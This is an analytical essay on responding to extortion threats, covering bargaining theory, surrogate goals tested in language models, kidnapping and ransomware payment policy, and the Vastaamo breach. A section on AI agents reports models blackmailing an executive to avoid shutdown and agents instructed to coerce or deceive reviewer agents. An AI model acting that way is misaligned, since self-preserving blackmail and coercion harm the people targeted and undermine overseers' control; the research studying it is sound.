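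The file game has one asymmetry, which is that a successful threat wastes 5 as well as moving 30 from one side to the other. Agents who expected to make threats about as often as they received them would therefore all gain from a rule against threats. But this gives a gang with no files worth stealing no reason to stop making threats.

Samin had advised responding to a threatener who can't be moved, such as a stone with "Threat" written on it, as one would to any other threatener. Another reader asked about boulders, which any sensible driver swerves to avoid. That gives threateners a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replied that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder but not for someone who became one because he expected drivers to swerve. This is Yudkowsky's criterion for coercion again, and it works if the target can tell the two cases apart. The target of a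 ransomware gang usually can, because somebody collects the money even if the software that sends the letters can't be moved.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the CLR agenda, raised a more serious difficulty in reply to Samin's comment on it. He agreed that it makes no sense to commit to threatening someone you already know has a policy of refusing. But the threatener may have committed earlier, when he reasonably expected a different policy, and learning that he was wrong doesn't release him. In the file game, he would commit if he thought the chance of payment was above the 37.5 per cent he needs to break even, and some of the targets he was wrong about would lose their privacy.

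In April 2025 the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposed that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The post still claims that the method stops a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster. Nobody has shown that threateners must give way, so it seems wise for a target to plan for one who won't.

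### Paying some of the time

Samin's own proposal reduces the damage. It adapts a rule from a novel by Yudkowsky for the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If she rejected every unfair offer instead, she would get nothing from any of them. When the sum is $10 and the fair share is $5, a proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if she accepts, so she accepts slightly less than five times in six, and he expects slightly less than $5. She accepts an offer of $1 slightly less than five times in nine.

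People do something similar without calculating. *Ultimatum Game*, an article on the experiments, reports that people almost always accept $5, and that the further an offer falls below that, the more often they reject it.

The rule carries over to threats because, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, with both sides preferring some payment to the worst outcome. In the file game, the target wants the threatener to expect less than the 0 he would get by leaving her alone. If she pays with a probability of 0.35, he expects

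25 × 0.35 − 15 × 0.65 = −1,

so he has no reason to write. If he has blindly committed himself and writes anyway, her expected loss is 30 × 0.35 + 100 × 0.65, or 75.5, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing.

She has to set a lower probability for a larger demand.

| Demand | Chance that she pays | Threatener expects | Target's expected loss if threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | −0.2 | 33.4 |
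| 30 | 0.35 | −1 | 75.5 |
| 95 | 0.14 | −0.3 | 99.3 |

The saving from partial concession also depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener. In Samin's version of chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and a driver who holds his course gains only 5 if the other swerves. The other driver can swerve 97 per cent of the time and still leave him expecting less than the 2 he could have had by agreeing to toss a coin. If the threatener lost 100 instead of 10 by publishing the file, the target could concede 80 per cent of the time and he would still expect −1, while her expected loss would fall to 44. Publishing a file usually does the threatener little harm, so partial concession helps less against an infohazard threat than against a threat of mutual ruin.

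The target must know the threatener's payoffs to set the probability. If publishing would lower the threatener's payoff by 5 but the target believes it would lower it by 10, then at 0.35 he expects to gain 2.25, so her policy gives him a reason to make the threat it was meant to prevent. A threatener facing this policy would want to exaggerate how much publication would hurt him, which is the reverse of the usual bluff. Samin advises refusing outright when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

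The threatener must also believe that the target will abide by the draw. If the result is that she should not pay, she faces a loss of 100 and would like to draw again, and he would gladly let her. With two draws, each with a 0.35 chance of payment, the chance that she pays rises to 58 per cent, and he expects to gain about 8 if repeating the demand costs him nothing. She therefore has to bind herself to a single draw that he can check, such as the last two digits of a public lottery. A reader of Samin's post asked how anyone could announce such a procedure without being accused of gambling with people's lives. A hospital would certainly find it hard to explain to patients that their records were online because of a lottery draw.

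### Surrogate goals

Partial concession makes publication less frequent, while a surrogate goal is meant to make a failed threat harmless. CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to Caspar Oesterheld, who proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and the name to a 2017 blog post, Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In that post, an agent adds a "meaningless" goal to its existing goals as a decoy for threats.

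In the file game, the target might hand her decision to an AI agent and make it care as much about the threatener burning 10 of his own money as about publication. Burning the money would cost him exactly as much as publishing, but it wouldn't hurt her.

| What happens | He threatens to publish | He threatens to burn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | Target −30, threatener +25 | Target −30, threatener +25 |
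| The agent refuses and he carries out the threat | Target −100, threatener −15 | Target 0, threatener −15 |

If the agent pays 60 per cent of the time, the threatener expects to gain 9 from either threat. The target's expected loss is 58 if the threatener threatens to publish her file and 18 if he threatens to burn his own money. If the agent never pays and the threatener has committed himself to ignoring that, then under the second threat he burns his money and her file stays private.

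In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized a change like this as a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is "safe" if this holds however the players would have played the original game, so they can accept the change without agreeing about who would have won. The CLR agenda stresses that the players also needn't agree on a fair division, which classic bargaining solutions require, and that neither gives up any bargaining power.

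Since the threatener expects to gain equally from both threats, he might still choose the real one. The target could make the surrogate slightly more attractive by having the agent respond as strongly to a threat to burn 9, or by having it give in a little less often to threats of publication. The second method would leave her worse off if he failed to notice the surrogate.

She will also be tempted to cheat, because she loses nothing when he burns his money. If he suspects that the agent would pay only half the time to stop the burning, he expects 5 instead of 9 and goes back to threatening publication. So she has to keep paying as often as before. A surrogate goal protects her from the harm of failed threats but does not reduce extortion.

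The order of commitments matters for a similar reason. A target who expected a surrogate to absorb the damage might first commit to refusing everything, since refusing would no longer hurt her. A threatener who foresaw this would be foolish to accept the surrogate. The CLR agenda therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. It warns that developers could rule them out by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval, which it couldn't get in a war that left no human to ask. One reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out themselves. The agenda says they probably will, but that the stakes justify making it more likely. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) plans tests to identify models whose reasoning would rule out safe Pareto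 improvements.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend a certain sum spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same sum. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

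The team compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples in which the model answered a surrogate threat as it would have answered the ordinary one. The third split the job into three separate conversations. The model first decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally answered the translation without having seen the original. The fourth was the same but used a model trained to translate.

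To measure success, the team sampled 20 answers to each version and estimated the squared difference between how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat and how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate. Fine-tuning did best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

A model that cares about burning money might start to care about it even outside threats, so the team also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices there by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt by more than 10 when the model couldn't reason before answering. Only the simple prompt noticeably lowered scores on standard tests of ability, and only for some models. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower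 with it, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method.

In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made matching the two responses trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The team wrote its prompts to correct both problems. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All the tested models were well behind the leading ones by 2026, so the failures of the simple prompt may be weak evidence about current systems.

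The experiment also had no threatener. It shows that a model can treat two threats alike, but it didn't test whether a threatener would believe that the model would do this, or would threaten the surrogate instead of what it stands in for.

### Promises that others can check

A threatener can trust a surrogate goal only if he can see how the agent makes its decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for safe Pareto improvements that require only promises whose breach could be detected afterwards. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce these promises, and people could play the game themselves instead of delegating it.

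In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Each hopes to get a payoff of 5 by sending its navy while the other only makes an announcement. No agreement could give both countries 5, because their combined payoff is at most 7. Instead, they agree to write their moves on slips of paper and turn them over together. Each promises to then carry out whatever the agreement prescribes for that pair of written moves.

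| Moves | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original plus 2. (The paper prints −5.5 in the bottom row, but its formula gives −4.) The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the countries should choose the same moves, and neither does worse than in the old game whatever they choose. The better payoffs come from results that neither country would bring about alone. If both claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, they would get 8 and −1. A lottery that gives one country the 8 two times in three, and the other country the 8 the rest of the time, is worth 5 to the first and 2 to the second. When both slips say "navy", a coin toss decides between war and a joint announcement.

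Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, asked how often such agreements are possible. They generated 350,000 random games for two players with three to nine moves each. The kind of improvement that Oesterheld and Conitzer first proposed, in which players give their representatives new goals, existed in 6.4 per cent of the games. With games played using slips of paper, an improvement existed in 9 per cent, or 46.3 per cent if the players could also promise each other payments. That 46.3 per cent includes the 33 per cent of all games in which payments allowed only one player to gain, leaving about 13 per cent in which both could. The comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages, because real disputes aren't randomly generated.

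The 2026 paper also adds an outside bettor. In its version of chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome is worth 6 to the two of them together. The drivers promise that if both slips read "dare", they will choose one of the better outcomes instead of crashing, pay the bettor 24, and settle up so that each still loses 9, as in a crash. They sell the right to that 24 in advance and share the price whatever happens. A bettor who thinks that each driver will dare one time in six expects both to dare once in 36 games, so the right is worth two-thirds to him. This works in nearly any game where the total to be divided isn't fixed, provided that someone will buy the right.

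### What a thief would accept instead

An extortionist can't use most of these mechanisms. No court will enforce his side of a bargain over stolen records, and a gang that changes its name every few months has little reputation to lose. A surrogate goal requires less of him, since he only has to prefer the substitute threat. He could even prove he had carried it out by sending cryptocurrency to an address nobody can access. But a hospital's board can't easily convince him that it dreads that loss as much as publication, so the target would probably need an AI agent whose workings he could inspect.

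The substitute must also be as useful to the thief as the real threat, but publication has uses that burning money lacks. When Everest published Stadler Rail's files, other companies could see what might happen to them if they refused to pay. Burning money would frighten only targets with the same surrogate goal. A thief who wants to be famous for a leak, or who has a buyer for the file, gets nothing comparable from burning money.

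However, if the threatener burns money instead of publishing, the file stays secret and he can make the threat again next week. If he values that chance, he would accept a substitute that cost him more than publication, and the target would need to demand one to avoid encouraging him.

It is hard to decide how much the thief should lose by carrying out the substitute threat, because only he knows how much he would lose by publishing. Baumann identified this as a main obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and set out to model it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). He wants a surrogate to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that it makes threatening neither more nor less attractive. In the file game, suppose the agent pays 60 per cent of the time and the thief loses 10 by carrying out the substitute threat. A thief who would lose only 2 by publishing expects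 12.2 from the real threat and 9 from the substitute, so he ignores the surrogate. A thief who would lose 60 by publishing expects −11 from the real threat, so without the surrogate he would have left the target alone, but he now makes the substitute threat because he expects 9 from it.

With a pathogen's genetic sequence, the second mistake is more worrying than the first. Every police force in the world might hunt a thief who published it, and he might eventually be infected. A substitute that was much less risky for him would attract thieves whom those dangers now deter, and some of them might threaten publication after all.

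## What kidnapping, ransomware and AI experiments show about refusing

It is hard to observe whether refusing deters threats. The harm that follows a refusal, such as a death or a leak, is visible, but a threat that was deterred never happens. Researchers therefore have to estimate how many threats there would have been without a refusal. Governments have refused kidnappers for decades, and researchers still disagree about whether refusing worked.

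### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The American no-concessions policy grew out of President Nixon's answer to a question about one hostage case, according to *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018). In March 1973, terrorists holding diplomats in Khartoum demanded the release of several prisoners, including Robert Kennedy's assassin. Nixon told reporters at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard this on the news and within hours murdered two Americans and a Belgian.

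The best evidence that such a policy prevents kidnappings is in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). They studied politically motivated kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 in three groups of countries. The first was the United States and the United Kingdom, which both say they don't pay terrorists. The second was the rest of the European Union, and the third was ten countries with a reputation for conceding: Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Eight of those ten are also in the second group, so the results for the two groups are not independent.

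| Nationality of hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the EU | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

These groups differ less in practice than in reputation. Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions more often for American hostages than for hostages from the ten conceding countries. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of the concessions for Americans, and the Reagan administration's secret arms deals probably account for others.

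The statistical model treats kidnappings as rare events that happen at some average monthly rate. It identifies dates when the rate changed and estimates how much the rate rose after terrorists had won concessions. For 2001–2013, Brandt and colleagues found that terrorists' successes led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period the range was 26 to 57 per cent. Todd Sandler said in a university press release that a government that gets one person back by giving in will have about one more person taken (Horner 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*).

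The press release also misleadingly says that countries that negotiated faced up to 87 per cent more kidnappings than countries that didn't. As Jenkins explains, the 87 per cent is an estimate of how much the rate for Americans and Britons would have risen if their governments had conceded. Sandler accepts that terrorists took more Americans than any other nationality, 84 between 2001 and the time of the study. He thinks the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid.

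### The comparison between countries

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had seized since 2001. The table below shows the percentages of hostages murdered, calculated from the think tank's counts.

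| Nationality | Taken hostage | Murdered | Share murdered | Share freed by jihadist groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% | 25% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% | 33% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% | 81% (EU citizens only) |

Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking at RAND since the 1970s, found no sign of deterrence in older data either. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Announcing the policy in 1973 had no visible effect, but with an average of about eight victims a year, even a large effect would be hard to see.

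### Why the studies disagree

New America compares countries with one another, while Brandt and colleagues compare what happened with what their model estimates would have happened otherwise. Suppose one country refuses and has 20 kidnappings a year, but would have had 37 if it had conceded. Another concedes and has 15, but would have had 9 if it had refused. Either country has fewer kidnappings if it refuses, yet the one that refuses has more than the one that concedes, perhaps because it has more citizens in dangerous places or more enemies.

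So New America's totals can't refute the model, but the model could still be wrong. A terrorist group that gains territory can take more hostages and hold out for better terms. Concessions and kidnappings would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's affiliates took many of their hostages in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Citizens of countries that made concessions could therefore have been kidnapped more often because they were nearby, not because their governments conceded.

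The studies also count hostages differently. New America counts people and includes victims of pirates, so one large incident can change a country's position. In a similar study that Jenkins reviews, from the US military academy at West Point, one incident in Niger accounted for 22 Italian hostages, and two incidents accounted for 77 Turkish hostages.

Another explanation is that kidnappers often don't know whom they are seizing. The West Point researchers concluded that many victims were in the wrong place at the wrong time, and that their nationality affected what happened to them afterwards. If so, a ransom paid for a French hostage encourages kidnappers to seize any foreigner, including Americans. Paying would then increase kidnapping generally without making the French a particular target. One government's refusal would do little to protect its own citizens, because kidnappers often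 couldn't tell them apart from other foreigners.

The American policy also isn't a clean test of refusal. It binds only the government, so families and companies can pay, and other governments sometimes concede on America's behalf. The authorities never identified the kidnappers of 118 of the 356 Americans in the database. Jenkins thinks most of these kidnappers were criminals who wanted cash and didn't care who paid it.

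Jenkins judges the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping to be stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it, which seems right. *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) calls the policy an effective way to reduce hostage-taking, but it relies on Brandt and colleagues for this and adds no independent evidence.

### What stopped kidnappings in Latin America

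RAND's early case studies suggest that catching kidnappers matters more than refusing their demands. In September 1969 Brazil released 15 prisoners to free the American ambassador. The next year it released 40 for the German ambassador and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Jenkins reads this as a sign that conceding invited more kidnappings and larger demands. But Brazil also made mass arrests after each release, including about 8,000 around the time of the last kidnapping, and the kidnapping groups eventually collapsed. Uruguay refused to release prisoners, and kidnappings continued there for a while too. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina.

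Argentina's government refused to concede, so guerrillas switched to kidnapping corporate executives, whose employers paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The kidnappings ended only when the military regime destroyed the guerrilla groups, in a campaign that also crushed peaceful opposition.

In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms in criminal kidnappings, sometimes with the FBI's help. The crime is still rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers. Conceding is less dangerous when the threatener is unlikely to enjoy the money. But Brandt and colleagues found that terrorist casualties generally did not reduce kidnappings in their data. They attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. Killing a few members of a large group is also different from destroying it.

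### The cost to people already held

There is much less doubt that refusing endangers existing hostages. New America counts 14 releases among the 16 continental Europeans whom Islamic State held in Syria. Of the four Americans, three were murdered and one died in captivity.

Policy may not explain the whole difference. Islamic State was at war with the United States and Britain, so it had reasons to kill their citizens in public whatever their governments offered. But jihadist groups were also hostile to France, and they released French hostages far more often. France also allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because in 2010 it resolved to pay less and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French deaths in the database, 12 came after a failed rescue that year. Those figures combine the effects of refusing and of rescue attempts, which killed the hostage in a fifth of the cases involving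 jihadists.

Combining New America's figures with Sandler's estimate shows how close the decision is. Suppose that a conceding government gets back 81 per cent of hostages, a refusing one gets back 25 per cent, and policy explains all of this difference. Suppose also that each successful concession leads to one more kidnapping and refusals lead to none. The conceding government frees a hostage, faces another kidnapping, and so on until a concession fails. On average, kidnappers take 5.3 people, one of whom never comes home. The refusing government loses an average of 0.75 people, so it does better.

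But if a concession led to only half a kidnapping on average, the conceding government would lose 0.32 people and do better than one that refused. The two policies break even at about 0.92 kidnappings per concession, close to Sandler's "approximately" one. The calculation leaves out the time people spend in captivity and what terrorists do with the ransoms, both of which favour refusing. It also assumes that refusal causes the entire gap in deterrence and the entire gap in deaths, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly right.

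Governments that pledge not to pay ransoms often pay them anyway. Mertes and colleagues note that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon after the G8 countries pledged in 2013 not to pay terrorists. In one of their surveys, 301 Americans rated their agreement that the government should never concede at about 5 out of 7 on average. But in the later studies, telling people about the benefits of conceding made them more willing to concede. A popular pledge may therefore be hard to keep once the public knows who the hostage is.

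Paying for silence is less reliable than paying for a hostage's release, as PowerSchool's case showed. Conceding to a threat to publish therefore probably gains the target less than kidnapping release rates suggest.

### Banning ransomware payments

On 3 December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. Central government already had a policy of not paying. Other businesses could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities about any payment, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*.

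The ban is expected to cover data-only extortion, in which the thief threatens to publish stolen data but doesn't lock the victim's computers. The Cabinet Office did not say so directly, but Zorz (2026), in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*, cites a BBC report that it will. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* also reports that the rules are expected to cover stolen data even if the victim's computers still work. Otherwise, a hospital could avoid the ban by saying it paid only to stop the data from being published.

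These measures are not yet law. The government intends to include them in its National Security Bill but has given no start date. Organisations that pay could face fines, though the details of penalties and enforcement are still to come. According to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*, 72 per cent of respondents to a 2025 consultation supported a targeted ban and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks, but their opinions are weak evidence that it would work.

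The main objection is that gangs will attack organisations that can still pay, as Argentina's guerrillas did. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT made this argument to Infosecurity Magazine and added that many public bodies already had policies against paying. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, told the BBC that a ban would have to be much broader to stop the attacks. The government considers it disproportionate to ban all private companies from paying.

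Other critics doubt that gangs would notice the ban. Some participants at a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, said that most attackers are opportunists who don't specifically target British victims, and that Britain probably has less than a tenth of the world's victims. Suppose the bodies covered by the ban make up 2 per cent of all victims, and half of all victims pay. If the covered bodies stopped paying, the share of victims worldwide who pay would fall from 50 to 49 per cent. Attackers who don't check whom they are attacking would carry on as before, and the covered bodies would suffer the consequences of refusing.

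Refusing to pay can have serious consequences. The British Library suffered disruption after it refused in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The ban could still work against gangs that do choose their victims, and it would change behaviour most among public bodies. In a survey by Sophos (2026), a security company, 72 per cent of state and local government organisations paid, the highest share of any sector.

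Data-only extortion gives gangs another way around the ban. A private supplier may also hold a hospital's patient records on its computers. If the ban doesn't cover the supplier, a thief can demand the money from it and threaten the same patients. Respondents to the consultation disagreed about extending the ban to supply chains, and the government had not decided when it replied.

Two American states already ban public bodies from paying ransoms to cyberattackers. North Carolina's 2021 law also forbids state and local bodies to communicate with attackers, but it is written for attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it, so it is a poor fit for threats to publish data. Florida's 2022 law covers state agencies, counties and municipalities, and its definition of a ransom demand includes a demand to prevent publication. These laws are weak evidence about deterrence because each state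 imposed its ban on all the bodies it covered at once. The only comparison is with other states, which differ in how often gangs attack them and how many attacks they report. Italy and Colombia once outlawed ransom payments to kidnappers, and Jenkins found little apparent effect.

### Fewer victims pay, but attacks continue

Victims of ransomware seem to be refusing more often even without a ban. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The number of attacks that gangs claimed still rose by 50 per cent in 2025, which suggests that refusing does not deter them quickly.

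But a count of claimed attacks is a poor measure of deterrence, because gangs mainly name victims who haven't paid. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and gangs list only the victims who refuse to pay. If the share paying falls from 64 to 29 per cent, the number of listed victims rises from 360 to 710 with no change in the number of attacks. Some of the increase in claimed attacks may therefore reflect more victims refusing to pay, rather than a failure of refusal to deter attacks.

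The gangs' income is a better guide to their incentives, and it hardly changed. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024, and expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. The Record attributes this rise to gangs pursuing larger victims, while Computing says victims hoped that paying more would persuade criminals to delete their data.

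Larger payments can cancel the effect of more refusals. In the file game, a payment rate of 29 per cent would deter a committed threatener who demands 30, but not one who demands 60. Attacks have also become cheaper to start, as the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

Payment rates vary so much between sources that even the trend is uncertain. Sophos found that 48 per cent of victims with encrypted data paid, about the same as its four-year average. Victims paid in 23 per cent of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2025, and in 19 per cent of those where the gang had only stolen data, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*. Sophos surveys organisations, while Coveware counts its own clients, who have expert help, so the two figures cover different groups of victims.

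Coveware's figures suggest that threats to publish stolen data are less effective than threats to keep systems locked. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Groups May Pivot Back to Encryption as Data Theft Tactics Falter* reports Coveware's warning that gangs may go back to encrypting data to regain leverage. If they do, refusing to pay to stop publication would have reduced one kind of threat but encouraged another, which could be worse for a hospital.

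Other gangs have looked for victims with more sensitive files. In the second quarter of 2026, the share of victims who paid fell to a record low in Coveware's cases, but the average payment rose by 176 per cent to $1.88 million. Coveware attributes the rise to a few very large payments over stolen data, driven largely by a group called Silent Ransom that stole confidential files from prominent law firms. The median payment was only $150,000. Widespread refusal seems to have done little to protect firms with exceptionally damaging files.

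### Threats made by AI agents

Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems, because researchers can see every threat and repeat the same situation many times. In 2025 Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. The models learned that an executive planned to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down, so these rates don't predict how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

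The test shows that a model could invent a blackmail threat without anyone suggesting it. It doesn't show whether refusing works, because the test ended with the threat and nobody measured what effect the executive's answer would have had.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) included both an agent seeking approval and an agent deciding whether to give it. In the main tests, the first agent asked the second to approve something that the rules gave it reason to reject: a plan for handling personal data, a piece of insecure code or a flawed research report. The researchers told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or put a named person at risk. None of the threats was to release information, so the experiment is about coercion in general.

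Coercion was the least effective tactic. Telling an agent to coerce raised the approval rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 18.9 for persuasion and 31.2 for deception. In runs where the agent actually tried coercion and followed its other instructions, the increase was 15 points. Coercion had no effect on the data-protection reviews. These figures probably overstate the effect of threats, because an agent trying to coerce could keep going after a rejection, while ordinary runs ended with the reviewer's first decision.

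When the reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77 per cent of the time. They did this even when the rejection put the named person at risk. They never gave the coercion as their reason for rejecting, but in 13 per cent of its rejections Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that giving in to coercion would be a failure in itself.

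The reviewers ignored the threat and judged the request on its merits, so they could still approve a good request from an agent that had threatened them, whereas a no-concessions policy would require them to reject it. Ignoring threats is enough to make them useless if the target really does it, and it avoids punishing someone whose complaint is justified.

The reviewers may not always have given in because of the threats. They approved 943 requests after a threat, nearly all either in their first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. They never gave the threat as a reason in their approval messages. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments may have persuaded the reviewers, or may have given them a respectable excuse to back down. Schelling described people using excuses this way, but a transcript can't show which explanation is right. The agents that threatened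 most weren't more successful. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 per cent of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did in these tests, yet both got approval 18 per cent of the time.

The later Claude models made threats far less often than Claude Opus 4 had in Anthropic's test. Across all environments, Claude Opus 4.6 threatened the other agent in 17 of 2,221 coercion runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240, although the researchers had told them to coerce. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run of the review tests. The newer Claude models might still make threats in the 2025 test, where the model came up with the threat itself and its own survival was at stake. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested, and the 2026 study did not control for this.

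In another test, two agents negotiated the time of a meeting. The agent told to coerce got its preferred time in 53.5 per cent of runs, but 44.7 per cent ended without a meeting. Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise, which the other agent turned down, and both ended up worse off. The time limit was shorter in these runs than in the others, so some pairs might have agreed with more time.

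Refusing couldn't have prevented any of these threats, because the researchers had told the first agent to make them and every run started fresh. The surrogate-goal experiment couldn't measure deterrence either, because it had targets but no threatener. To measure deterrence, an experiment would have to let an agent see how each target had responded to earlier threats and then decide for itself whether to threaten anyone.

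## When the public would bear the harm

In the file game, the target who refuses to pay also suffers if the threatener publishes. But when a file holds other people's secrets, or a method that could kill them, those people can suffer for the target's refusal. This happened in Finland in 2020 to patients of Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy clinics.

### The Vastaamo patients

A hacker broke into Vastaamo's database in 2018 and copied the records of about 33,000 patients, including their therapists' notes. Two years later he demanded about €450,000 from the company. Krebs on Security's *Hacker Charged With Extorting Online Psychotherapy Service* (2022) quotes his argument that this was "less than 10 euros per patient" and a small part of the company's yearly revenue. Vastaamo refused, and he turned to the patients. According to ITPro's *Hackers demand ransom from therapy patients after clinic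 data breach*, he told one of them that the clinic hadn't paid, so the patient would have to pay €200 to keep his therapy notes private. He demanded €500 from others.

The news site DIGIT reported that the authorities advised patients not to pay or reply, and nearly all seem to have refused. An appeal court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of 20 completed extortions and 20,746 attempts, according to *Hovioikeus kovensi Aleksanteri Kivimäen Vastaamo-tuomion kuuteen vuoteen ja 11 kuukauteen* in Maaseudun Tulevaisuus. If those 20 victims paid €500 each, he collected €10,000 from them, though others may have paid without telling the police.

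Their refusal didn't keep the notes private. The hacker had already published about 300 records to put pressure on the company. On Friday 23 October 2020, he uploaded the whole archive and then quickly deleted it, according to Krebs on Security. ITPro reports that he turned from extorting the company to extorting the patients that weekend. If both are right, he was asking patients to pay for the secrecy of notes he had already released. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* instead says he published the notes after many patients had refused to pay.

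Either way, a patient who paid was relying on a man who could release everyone's notes in a single file. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that when someone threatens many people at once, each is tempted to let the others pay, and a payment may be wasted if the threatener carries out the threat because others refused. The essay tentatively suggests that dividing one target into many could therefore discourage extortion. It didn't in Finland, probably because emails cost so little to send that one payer in a thousand is enough to cover the cost of writing to the rest.

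### Who may refuse for someone else

Suppose the average patient would have paid €1,000 to keep the notes private. Publication would then do €33 million of harm, so a €450,000 ransom would be worth paying for the patients' sake if it cut the chance of publication by more than about 1.4 percentage points. A company that counted only its own losses would probably want a much larger reduction before paying.

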